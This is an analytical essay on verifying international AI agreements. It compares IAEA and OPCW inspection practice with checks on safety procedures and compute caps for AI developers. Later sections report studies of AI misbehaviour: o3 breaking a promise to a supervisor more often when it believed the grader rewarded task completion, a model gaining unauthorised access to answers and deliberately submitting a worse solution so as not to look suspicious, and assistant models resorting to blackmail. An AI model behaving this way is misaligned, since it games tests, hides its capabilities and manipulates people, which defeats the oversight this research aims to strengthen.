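The IAEA checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In 2023 its inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field, according to NEI Magazine, on more than 3,000 activities at over 1,300 sites. That averages a little under five days per activity. If an inspector can spend 100 days a year in the field, this work takes about 140 people, not counting the time needed to analyse samples and plan trips. The IAEA gives similar numbers of activities and sites for 2024, when it applied safeguards in 190 states.

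For decades the agency assigned inspection days mainly by the amount and type of nuclear material that states declared. It measured the material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors came more often to plants that held more of these quantities, and to plants whose material needed less processing before use in a weapon. Identical plants got the same treatment whether they were in a friendly democracy or a dictatorship.

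The rule was easy to defend because it did not discriminate against any country, but it sent much of the inspection effort to Canada, Germany and Japan. These countries had large civilian nuclear industries, though few people thought they were the most likely to be building a bomb in secret. Canadian reactors refuel while they run, so spent fuel comes out all year and inspectors have more to count. Japan had plants that handled separated plutonium, which needs especially frequent checks.

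Iraq had declared little nuclear material and received few inspections. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared fuel in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency much wider access, and its inspectors uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. The agency had met its own targets in Iraq, because none of the declared material was missing.

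The main response was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997 and that states can accept on top of their existing safeguards. States that accept it also report related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts, and give inspectors short-notice access to places outside the declared inventory.

This wider view eventually let the agency make fewer routine visits. If inspectors find no sign of diverted material or undeclared activity, the IAEA can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It can then apply "integrated safeguards", with fewer scheduled inspections and more random ones. At ordinary power reactors, for instance, the agency relaxed its target for detecting missing spent fuel from three months to a year, which removed the main reason for quarterly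 visits.

Moving states to integrated safeguards has taken a long time. In 2024, according to a summary by Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 of them, and 71 of those were under integrated safeguards. It was still evaluating another 61 for undeclared activity. The inspection days that integrated safeguards save also have to cover a growing industry. Massimo Aparo, the IAEA's head of safeguards, says in NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* that the amount of material and the number of facilities keep increasing.

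The agency also began to plan its inspections state by state. Analysts would work out how a particular country could plausibly acquire material for a weapon, given its industry and expertise, and direct inspections at those routes. Around 2012 Russia objected, and some non-aligned states shared its concerns. They feared that the agency would choose whom to inspect based on foreign intelligence and political judgements, whereas under the old rule it had considered only material. The secretariat had to explain the idea to member states in a report in 2013 and a much longer one in 2014, and it promised to rely on objective factors.

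An AI inspectorate that assigned visits by the number of declared chips would spend most of its time in the biggest and best-documented data centres, a mistake similar to the IAEA's before 1991. Reviews of safety procedures concentrate even more on declared activity, because an inspector can only review the training of a model that the developer has declared. The Iraqi case is therefore evidence for putting some effort into searching for undeclared activity, whatever inspectors check at declared sites. It is weaker evidence about how to divide the remaining effort between checking procedures and checking limits.

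### How the OPCW chooses chemical plants

The OPCW enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and subjects civilian industry to inspection. The convention lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few uses besides weapons, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry uses in large amounts. Inspectors also visit "other chemical production facilities", which make unlisted organic chemicals, sometimes on equipment that a government could convert to make weapons.

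Member states set the total number of these industry inspections in the budget and divide it among the classes. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015) gives the split of the 241 inspections for 2015: 11 for Schedule 1, 42 for Schedule 2, 19 for Schedule 3 and 169 for other facilities. The "other facilities" class had 4,278 inspectable sites, so at that rate each would be inspected about once every 25 years on average.

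Choosing which of those sites to visit has been a problem since inspections began in 2000. At first the OPCW picked a state at random, giving each state the same chance, and then picked a plant within it. A plant in a country with only two or three plants was therefore far more likely to be inspected than one in a country with hundreds. From 2008 the agency picked plants directly, weighting the selection by geography and by each plant's relevance to weapons.

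The current method dates from 2012, and the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets it out in full. Each plant site gets a relevance score:

score = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

N is the number of relevant plants on the site. M is 3 if the site makes between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year and 1 otherwise. G is 1, 3 or 7 depending on the type of product. P is 7 if any plant makes compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements common in chemical weapons, and 1 otherwise. A is 1 if nobody has inspected the site for ten years, and lower after a recent visit.

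For example, a never-inspected site with four plants that make 5,000 tonnes of a high-risk product a year, including phosphorus compounds, scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1 = 1,176. A single plant that makes 50,000 tonnes of a low-risk chemical scores 1.

The OPCW then sorts each state's uninspected sites into thirds by score. It selects 85% of sites for first inspections from the top third, 10% from the middle and 5% from the bottom, and reserves a separate share of inspections for repeat visits. It includes some low-scoring plants because a government that wanted to cheat would otherwise know where to do it.

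Geography weakens this targeting considerably. Half of a state's chance in each draw depends on a points formula, one plus half the square root of its number of sites. A state with 4 sites in the draw gets 2 points and a state with 400 gets 11, so each site in the smaller state has about 18 times as many points. The other half depends on the relevance scores, which also enter through a square root. A state need not accept more than 20 inspections of Schedule 3 and other plants a year, and the limit is lower for a state with fewer than 340 such sites.

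Member states also want inspections to reach many countries. Under guidelines from 2011, inspectors should visit at least half, and preferably 60%, of the states with inspectable sites each year. The plan for 2021 covered 44 of 79 such states, or 56%, according to an OPCW report (2022). If risk had been the only criterion, some of those visits would presumably have gone to more relevant plants.

The convention lets states propose how to weight the selection, but they have never agreed on how to use those proposals. The 2012 method was therefore only an interim measure, like the one before it, and the OPCW (2023) still described it as interim.

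### Fixed quotas and sudden demands

States also disagree about the total number of inspections. The OPCW (2025) approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, though the 2027 funding is only preliminary. India objected to the lower number in *Agenda 10(e)*, arguing that the budget could pay for 241 inspections without growing and that this would only restore the earlier level. The British government, in its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, welcomed the planned return to 241.

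The budget seems to support India's point. The 2026 verification chapter works out to about €158,000 per industry inspection, though it also funds other work, including checks on declared weapons and their destruction. The chapter grows by €963,000 in 2027, when 31 more inspections are planned. If the whole increase paid for those inspections, each would cost about €31,000. An additional inspection can cost much less than the average one once an inspectorate has its staff, laboratories and procedures. A new AI inspectorate would have to pay for all of these first, so its early inspections would look expensive.

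The OPCW has also had to find capacity for Syria. More than 100 locations there may have been part of the former government's chemical weapons programme, according to the OPCW (2026), and inspectors have visited 20 of them since March 2025. They have received 34 boxes holding more than 50,000 pages of documents, which the agency's experts are analysing. Member states set up a special fund for the mission with about €438,000 from an earlier budget surplus, but they expect voluntary contributions to pay for most of the mission.

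For an urgent case, states found money outside the normal budget instead of openly taking it from routine inspections. But the experts who read Syrian documents are probably harder to find than the money, and they can't prepare other inspections while they do that work. A crisis over a suspected secret AI project would compete with other inspections for specialists, even if governments paid for the investigation separately.

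### How AI differs from nuclear material and chemicals

Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States, so even a small inspectorate could review safety procedures at all of them every year, without a lottery like the OPCW's to choose among them. But it would lack the time to examine any one of them properly. A developer may change its model between visits, and a reviewer who spends two days on a safety case could easily miss problems that two months of work would find.

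The search for hidden computing power looks more like chemical inspection, since many sites could be in breach. Parshall's estimate of 235,000 possible host sites in the United States is about 55 times the number of plants that the OPCW had to choose from in 2015. An inspectorate could rank the sites by electricity use, much as the OPCW ranks plants by products and output. But the OPCW tuned its formula by comparing scores with what inspectors had found at plants. Nobody has searched for hidden AI chips under a treaty, so the first ranking would be largely guesswork. It would make sense to choose more of the early visits at random, partly to learn which warning signs are reliable.

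Geographic balance would be less useful for AI than it is for chemicals. An agreement to restrain the most capable models would mostly concern the United States and China, and sending inspectors to many other countries for fairness would leave fewer for those two. With inspections concentrated in two countries, a ceiling of 20 visits per state would limit nearly the whole regime. Each government would also see every shift of effort as a shift towards or away from itself. Russia's objection to planning by state suggests how they might react if intelligence reports led inspectors to concentrate on one of them.

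The OPCW's experience also shows that it matters who can reassign inspectors. Its director-general can adjust the share of repeat visits without a new treaty, and that share rose from 5% in 2011 to 20% in 2015. Member states must decide any change to the total number of inspections, and they have so far failed to agree on a permanent selection method. If an AI treaty fixed separate quotas for safety reviews, chip inspections and model tests, inspectors might have to keep to them long after a better use of their time became obvious. Negotiators could instead set the total and a minimum for each target, and let the inspectorate reallocate the rest every year.

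## Checking safety procedures: what can be confirmed and what stays unknown

Suppose a treaty requires developers to give every covered model an agreed course of safety training and to run two agreed tests before release. According to the second premise, an inspector who confirms that a developer has done both still gains little assurance. Whether that is right depends on what the inspector can confirm and how much the confirmed steps reduce harm.

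Baker and colleagues would first restate such a rule as a claim about models, data and code, so that it is specific enough for an inspector to check. For example, "the developer trained the model to refuse requests for weapons" would become "these weights came from running this code on these examples".

### Matching the record to the training

The easiest check uses cryptographic commitments. The developer keeps its code and data files but gives the inspectors a hash of each one, which is a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors learn almost nothing about a file's contents from its hash. If the developer later shows them the file, they recompute the hash and compare. A match proves that the file is the one the developer committed to, but it doesn't show that the developer ever trained a model on it.

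Inspectors can establish that by re-running part of the training. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, at intervals during the run. Inspectors pick a random pair of neighbouring checkpoints, run the declared code on the declared data from the earlier one, and check whether they get the later one. This takes only a small fraction of the original computing power. The result will rarely match exactly, because AI chips introduce small random differences, so inspectors need to allow a margin for honest error. *OVIG* (2026) sets such a margin from experiments and compares gradients, which determine how each training step changes the weights.

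Inspectors should sample the safety training separately from the rest of the run. If safety training makes up 1% of a run and they re-run 50 segments drawn at random from the whole, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 comes from the safety training (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

Re-running exposes weights, code and data, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Most proposals therefore place it in a data centre that both sides trust. In Baker and colleagues' version, the Verifier supplies and secures the computers, while the Prover controls everything that leaves the building, which is ideally only a verdict such as "matches" or "does not match". Nobody has yet built such a facility for rival governments.

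Liu and Sharma built a working system for a related purpose, letting machine-learning researchers prove how they trained their models (*Training Witnesses*, 2026). Their software records every update to the weights in a signed chain and replays a random 1% of updates. If 300 updates were forged, replay alone would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, but if ten were forged, the chance would be only about 10%. So the software also stores a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, which makes it hard to alter the weights between entries. The system slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19.

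The largest test model had about 2 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. The practical version also assumes that a cheating developer cannot forge or modify the disguised program that signs the record. That may be reasonable for academics competing on a leaderboard, but a government with its own chip engineers and codebreakers is a much stronger opponent. The verifier also needs access to the model and its training data to run the fullest set of checks, so rivals would still want a trusted data centre.

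Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle avoid that exposure. They prove cryptographically that a computation took place as declared and reveal nothing else about it. *OVIG* describes current versions as costly and difficult to use at scale, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates cryptographic proof of training as still requiring research and development. But Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argue in a June 2026 paper, cited by Liu and Sharma, that zero-knowledge verification is possible for frontier training.

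### Why safety training is harder to confirm than pre-training

A dishonest developer could prepare a record that re-runs perfectly and still describes training that never happened. For example, the declared "training" code might simply overwrite the weights with values hidden in the data. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring code in the standard form of gradient descent:

new weights = old weights + u(gradients so far)

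Here, u must be a short, simple function, which leaves little room to hide finished weights in it. The Verifier can also guard against forgery by imposing a random order on the training data, because many forgeries depend on a carefully chosen order.

This second defence does not suit some reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model generates its own data during training, there is no fixed list to shuffle. Developers use reinforcement learning for much of their safety training, so a defence that works for pre-training may be unavailable at the stage most relevant to a treaty on procedures. Baker and colleagues think that checking how the model generates the data might close this gap, but researchers have done little testing of this whole family of methods.

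Inspectors may miss training that uses little computing power. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They note that verifying a rule about 90% of a model's training data would be feasible, but verifying a rule about all of it might not be, because a developer could break that rule with very little computing power. A developer could also carry out the agreed safety training, pass inspection, and then briefly retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses anything. The record of the original training would still be accurate. Inspectors therefore also have to check that the weights in use match the ones they inspected, and account for the chips to rule out unrecorded training.

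Required tests have the same problem. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. Hashing the weights at both points would reveal any change, but not whether it mattered. Testing can be fairly discreet. Baker and colleagues report a pilot in which Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined ran confidential safety tests using security features built into chips. However, such features have a poor record against skilled attackers.

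### Logs, code and people

Safety work also includes experiments that leave no trace in the final weights, such as a failed attempt to break a model's safeguards. Developers can record these in a tamper-evident log, where each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so deleting or editing a result later breaks the chain. The log protects only what the developer enters, so a developer could run a test ten times on unrecorded chips and log only the best result without breaking the chain.

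Inspectors could also read the code. This takes little new technology, and Scher and Thiergart stress that greater access can often substitute for immature tools. But it exposes the developer's methods to the reviewer, who also has to confirm that the code shown is the code the chips run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a study on enforcing research bans, suggests having an AI system read everything and report only violations. Both sides would then have to trust that nobody can trick or sabotage the AI reviewer. The study also mentions a more conventional precedent, the full-time inspectors that the US nuclear regulator has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

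Employees know things that files don't show. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, so large projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant staff regularly visit an office secured by the Verifier, all for the same length of time, so that the employer can't tell who reported something. Each employee would use a supervised computer there to read the company's declarations about their own work and say whether they are true. If the parties agree on the questions in advance, the visits would reveal little confidential information. The method could fail if the developer confines the cheating to a few loyal people, and it will get weaker as AI systems replace more of the staff.

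The development times in the table are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024.

| Method | What it can confirm | What it exposes | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and a detailed training record | Files are the ones the developer committed to | Almost nothing until someone opens the files | Under 1 year |
| Partial re-running | Declared code and data lead to the declared weights | Weights, code and data, inside a trusted data centre | 1–5 years; 1–6 for the data centre |
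| Tamper-proof log | Nobody has altered or removed an entry | The subject and order of experiments | 1–3 years |
| Code review | The code carries out the agreed step | The developer's methods | 1–2 years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff accounts agree with the declarations | Little, if the parties restrict the questions | Under 1 year |

Baker and colleagues arrange such methods in six layers, each of which could eventually verify an agreement alone. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use, combined with re-running part of the computation. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. For checking safety procedures, the layers are less equal than this suggests. A power meter can help show how much computation took place, but only the re-running can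 distinguish training that teaches a model to refuse from training that teaches it to comply.

Baker and colleagues expect determined cheaters to get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress. Network taps, for instance, are at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device that would hash and timestamp all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that a developer could later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. Treaty drafters seem to have taken the difference in maturity into account. Of eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, seven include on-site inspectors, four cryptographic proof of training and three re-running. An agreement signed next year would have to rely mainly on people and on access to code.

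### Verifying a safety case

A treaty could require each developer to submit its own safety case for approval by an international body, rather than prescribe the same steps for everyone. Scher and Thiergart's appendix describes what inspectors would then have to check. The plan would cover how the developer will train the model, which tests it will run, which filters will screen the model's outputs, and what customers may use the model for. A developer might depart from the plan because it is expensive, turns out to be technically hard, or excludes a profitable use.

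What inspectors check depends on how the developer argues that its model is safe. If the developer argues that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, inspectors have to confirm that the test results are genuine and come from the right model. If it argues that safeguards would contain even a dangerous model, inspectors have to confirm that the filters are running on every copy in use, which is much easier if the weights stay in a few secure data centres. Scher and Thiergart estimated that tools for confirming this would take one to four years to develop.

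The other two arguments are harder to check. A developer can claim that a model capable of harm will behave well, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. Inspectors could re-run the training and repeat the experiments behind either claim. Even if every step matched, they would still have to judge whether such training produces a trustworthy model, and they couldn't settle that from any record of the training. Scher and Thiergart think that if the technology matured, their approach would probably show whether developers follow their safety cases, but they add that the safety cases themselves would still have to be good.

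A safety case improves on a fixed checklist in one respect, because the developer has to explain why its steps should work for this particular model and reviewers can reject the explanation.

### Three ways a confirmed procedure can fail

A developer may carry out a safety step badly. It could give a model 10,000 safety examples that are nearly all copies of one another, or assign its least experienced staff to attack the safeguards. A treaty can set minimum standards, but a developer that wants to save money will meet them as cheaply as possible. Inspection can reduce this problem, especially if the inspectors are experts who talk to the people who did the work.

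A developer may also carry out a safety procedure well and get no benefit because the procedure doesn't work. A model might learn to refuse dangerous requests in the form that testers use and still answer them in other forms. It might also behave well only when it detects signs that it is being checked. Better inspection wouldn't help in these cases, because inspectors would only confirm more accurately that the developer had carried out an ineffective procedure.

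A safety method may also work on today's models and fail on the next. Negotiators would probably choose procedures based on experiments with existing models, and the treaty would apply them to models with new abilities. Research on current systems can make success seem more or less likely, but no one can confirm that the method still works until it is tried on the new model.

In the formula for the return on inspection, better records raise Δp, the increase in compliance. Poor work, ineffective methods and methods that stop working all lower v, the rule's validity. Better ways to check records therefore do little to answer the second premise unless someone also studies v.

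### What the evidence says about validity

Much of the evidence on safety training comes from tests of how models behave. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides an aim during testing produces the same results as a model that never had the aim. Testing can therefore show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't rule out a hidden objective. They examined seven laws and guidelines on AI, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53, and found that none gives independent verifiers enough access to fully check the claims it asks developers to support.

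That would matter less if models didn't tend to behave differently for their graders. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this tendency in OpenAI's o3. They took versions of the model from different points in one reinforcement learning run and trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

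| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest 91% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards honesty. An inspector who saw only that result would probably have approved it. But the difference in honesty between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training, so the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it believed about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, its tendency to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers also rose on average, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

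The experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a model for which good test results are weak evidence. It doesn't show that safety training fails, because these versions of o3 had received none. Højmark and colleagues expect that standard alignment training may not remove the problem, since a model that pursues high scores can score the same as one with the intended aims. As preliminary support, they cite Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

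The problem extends beyond o3. Højmark and colleagues also quote Anthropic's published account of its model Claude Mythos gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers in a task. The model then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

On current evidence, the second premise looks right for broad claims about a model's aims. Inspectors could confirm every step of the training and the tests, and the model might still behave well only when it expects a grader to reward it.

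### The case for checking procedures anyway

Many procedures involve no claim about a model's aims. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural testing is often adequate for narrower properties, such as bias, robustness to specified attacks or the presence of a particular ability. They also describe experiments in which models acting as office assistants resorted to blackmail when their goals conflicted with their employer's. Controls that gave the models a way to escalate the conflict substantially reduced the blackmail, although the underlying tendency remained. For such a control, v is clearly above zero, at least in the situations researchers tested. A treaty that required controls of this kind would rest on better evidence than one that required "alignment training" in general.

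There is also promising evidence that deception can be detected from a model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu report that simple detectors trained on this activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers in realistic tests, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Independent verifiers don't currently get the access needed to run such detectors. A treaty on procedures could grant that access, which would make the procedure more valid as well as easier to check.

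Records are useful even if the procedure turns out to be worthless. If a model causes an accident two years after release, investigators can use a signed training record to find out which data the model was trained on and whether the developer skipped a step. Without the record, they have to rely on the developer's account. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could store programs securely and re-examine them when methods of analysis improve, which might deter a developer who expects today's inspectors to miss something.

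The parties can also replace a procedure as the science improves, without rebuilding everything, because much of the inspectors' work is the same whatever the rule. This is perhaps the best argument for starting with an imperfect procedure. But governments would have to agree to the replacement, and the OPCW's "interim" method for choosing which chemical plants to inspect was still in use more than ten years after its introduction.

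Inspection also makes cheating harder, because a developer who skips the safety training has to forge a record and keep the staff quiet. A government that opens its developers' records to a rival gives some evidence that it intends to keep the rest of the agreement.

### What a validation study would look like

Researchers could test a procedure before a treaty requires it. They might make 20 copies of one partly trained model and choose ten at random to receive the agreed safety training, while the other ten get the same amount of ordinary training. Before this training, a separate team would secretly give some copies in each group a harmful aim. Testers who did not know which copies were which would then look for harmful behaviour in tasks that the developer had never seen. Seth and Sankarapu describe a precedent for part of this, a blind exercise in which teams searched models for hidden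 objectives. Teams with tools for examining a model's internals did much better than a team that lacked access to the data.

The testers should also use Højmark and colleagues' method to test whether the models' good behaviour depends on what they believe about the grader, and compare the models' internal activity before and after the training. Adding a group of models given deliberately careless safety training would show how much the quality of training matters and whether inspectors could recognise poor work from the records. Repeating the study on each new generation of models, with predictions registered beforehand, would show how well the results apply to newer models. The study would still measure only bad behaviour in experiments, so officials would have to judge how closely that behaviour corresponds to catastrophic harm.

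Consider again the official who sees a one-in-five chance that safety training removes half of the expected harm, so that v is 0.1. Suppose the study gives a favourable result 80% of the time if the training works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. After a favourable result, the chance that the training works is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

This raises v to 0.25. With the other figures from the earlier example, the return on checking procedures becomes 0.0050, twice that of the compute cap. An unfavourable result lowers v to about 0.03 and the return to 0.0006, in which case the official should drop the procedure.

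A favourable result from a weaker study would raise v much less. If models can often recognise the tests and behave well for the testers, useless training might get a favourable result 60% of the time instead of 20%. Such a result then raises v only to 0.125, the level at which procedures and the cap give equal returns. If the official also thinks the method has only an even chance of working on the next generation of models, v falls to about 0.06, lower than before the study.

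## Checking limits on computing power

The third premise is that limits yield more assurance than procedures for the same effort. Researchers have worked out the compute cap in more detail than any other limit. Whether the premise holds for compute depends on how reliably inspectors could detect a forbidden training run and how dangerous a model developers could build without breaking the cap. Detection looks feasible, though burdensome. The harder problem is that developers can train a more capable model under the same cap every year.

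### Why governments would count chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and chips. Harack and colleagues consider chips the easiest of the three to control verifiably. Chips are physical objects that need electricity and cooling, while data and algorithms are files that people can copy in seconds and carry across a border in a pocket.

Very few factories make advanced AI chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the number of factories that matter at under 20. According to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print circuits. A government trying to make advanced chips in secret would have to reproduce one of the most complex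 industrial processes in the world.

There is also decent evidence that compute affects how capable a model is. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that compute thresholds rest on scaling laws, the observed relationship between the computation used to train a model and its performance. Safety training has no comparable evidence behind it. But scaling laws compare models built with similar methods, so they support a fixed cap on compute only while methods stay much the same.

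### Finding the chips

An inspectorate could look for data centres or for chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer chips because a government could more easily hide a large training run by dividing it among small data centres. A single cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 120 megawatts (MW) and would be hard to hide. If a government divided those chips among 20 sites of 5,000 each, each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at about 500 worldwide, so a 6 MW site would attract little attention.

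Hiding a data centre has become easier since Scher and Thiergart's study. Each year, chips perform about 1.6 times as much computation per watt as the year before. If that trend held for the two years after the study, a site with the computing power of 5,000 H100s now needs only about 2.3 MW. There are presumably also more ordinary data centres that it could be mistaken for.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers frontier-scale data centres impossible to hide because of their size and power use, and Barnett notes that relatively few large sites hold the vast majority of AI computing power. Inspectors could therefore find most of the world's AI chips fairly easily. But the number of chips they miss matters more for a cap than the share they find.

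Inspecting every large data centre would also waste effort. In 2024 more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI, and some data centres house classified government networks. An inspectorate that tracks chips rather than buildings records each chip as it leaves the factory and follows it through every resale to a declared site. For chips already sold, it has to work out where they are from owners' reports, sales records, visits and intelligence.

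Even with so few factories, chips can be hard to track. The Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A count at the factory would have included those chips but recorded the wrong owner. Barnett also notes that governments may stockpile chips before an agreement takes effect, or refuse to let anyone count those in military data centres.

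### Keeping track of them

The simplest method is to send inspectors to count the chips, check them for tampering and install cameras to confirm that none leave. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, this could start almost immediately. The inspected side has to reveal the number and type of its chips, but not what they are computing.

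A chip's location could also be checked remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel at most 300 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after four milliseconds must come from within 600 km. Servers in several places can narrow the location down to a region. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. But anyone who extracts the key can have another machine answer in the chip's place, and MIRI warns that the designers of current chips did not plan for an attacker with a state's resources.

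The basic technique works on existing hardware, and Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) mentions demonstrations on H100s. In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require some way of checking where exported chips are, whether by inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, one of its members, privately told a sponsor of the bill that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill was still pending in November 2026.

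Such a law would help the US government find smuggled chips but would give the Chinese government no information about American ones. For a treaty, both governments would have to trust the same mechanism, including its ability to resist tampering by the country that designed it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fitting existing chips with a secure processor in a tamper-proof case would take one to three years. They estimate that introducing chips with better built-in security and replacing most older chips with them would take two to five years.

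### Accounting for chip-hours

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can use compute accounting to rule out a forbidden run. They subtract the chip-hours used for all verified work from the total available, and the remainder must be too small for a violation.

A lower cap on the computing power used in a single run is harder to verify. Sixteen H100s need about a week for 10²² FLOP, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes roughly 270,000 chip-hours. A site with 5,000 H100s has 43.8 million chip-hours a year. To rule out a single run of 10²⁴ FLOP there, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.4% of those hours. If the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP, about 39% would be enough. A cheater could also combine unaccounted-for hours from several sites, which raises the required share further. In Dean and Larsen's example of a developer's declaration, 7% of computing power was idle. That is over ten times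 the share that could go unaccounted for under the lower cap, so inspectors would have to confirm that the chips declared idle were not in use.

Limits on network bandwidth could make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with 671 billion weights, like DeepSeek-V3, one full set of updates is about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per weight, while a chatbot's answer is a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can serve customers but can't efficiently join a large training run. This would require only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would check cables and switches without seeing any code.

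Bandwidth caps enforce a high limit on computing power better than a low one. By the same arithmetic, a group of 128 H100s that exchanged no data with the outside would take 24 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about three months to reach 10²⁴. Newer training methods also need less communication. Rahman now considers bandwidth caps weak protection, though his argument is mainly about hidden sites, where no inspector controls the cables.

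Workload classification tries to infer what chips are doing from outward signs such as power use and network traffic. Training a model and serving customers produce different patterns, which software can learn to recognise. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, find that cloud providers already collect most of the necessary data. They propose that providers verify their customers and report large jobs to a central body, which could notice when someone splits one training run among several accounts. They aim to delay violators, so that a run that would normally take up to 18 months takes three years or more.

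Their scheme relies on honest cloud providers, but under a treaty the provider might be helping its government cheat. Scher and Thiergart expect outward signs alone to be unreliable against a state, but they think classification could work within two years if inspectors had temporary access to code and could train the software on correctly labelled examples. They also describe a secure processor beside each AI chip that saves snapshots of the chip's memory, compares them with the declared work, and destroys the chip if someone opens the case.

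AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, with read-only access to internal messages, code and records of computing use. Governments could do this now, without new technology, but it would expose more secrets than any other method in the table.

| Method | Readiness | What the inspected side reveals |
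|---|---|---|
| Site visits and cameras | Almost immediate | Number and type of chips |
| Location reports from chips | Demonstrated; one to five years for tamper-resistant versions | Approximate location |
| Bandwidth limits | Minor changes to existing equipment | Network layout |
| Workload classification | Under two years | Patterns of power use and traffic, and code for a limited time |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Under two years to design and test | Little, if both sides trust the processor |
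| Inspectors inside companies | Immediate | Nearly everything |

This trade-off between access and technology explains why experts disagree so much about how soon verification could be ready. Harack and colleagues allow five years for rules on data-centre computation to become verifiable, but they are describing a system that protects each side's secrets, built from special-purpose verification hardware and a data centre that both sides trust. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. They suppose that distributed training works nearly as well as centralised training, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work. Governments willing to reveal more could start verifying earlier.

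### The draft ban above 10²⁴ FLOP

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft, proposed a worldwide moratorium based partly on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI explains in much more detail how inspectors would enforce one. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could train models below 10²² FLOP without approval, and people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, until researchers have a record of solving alignment problems.

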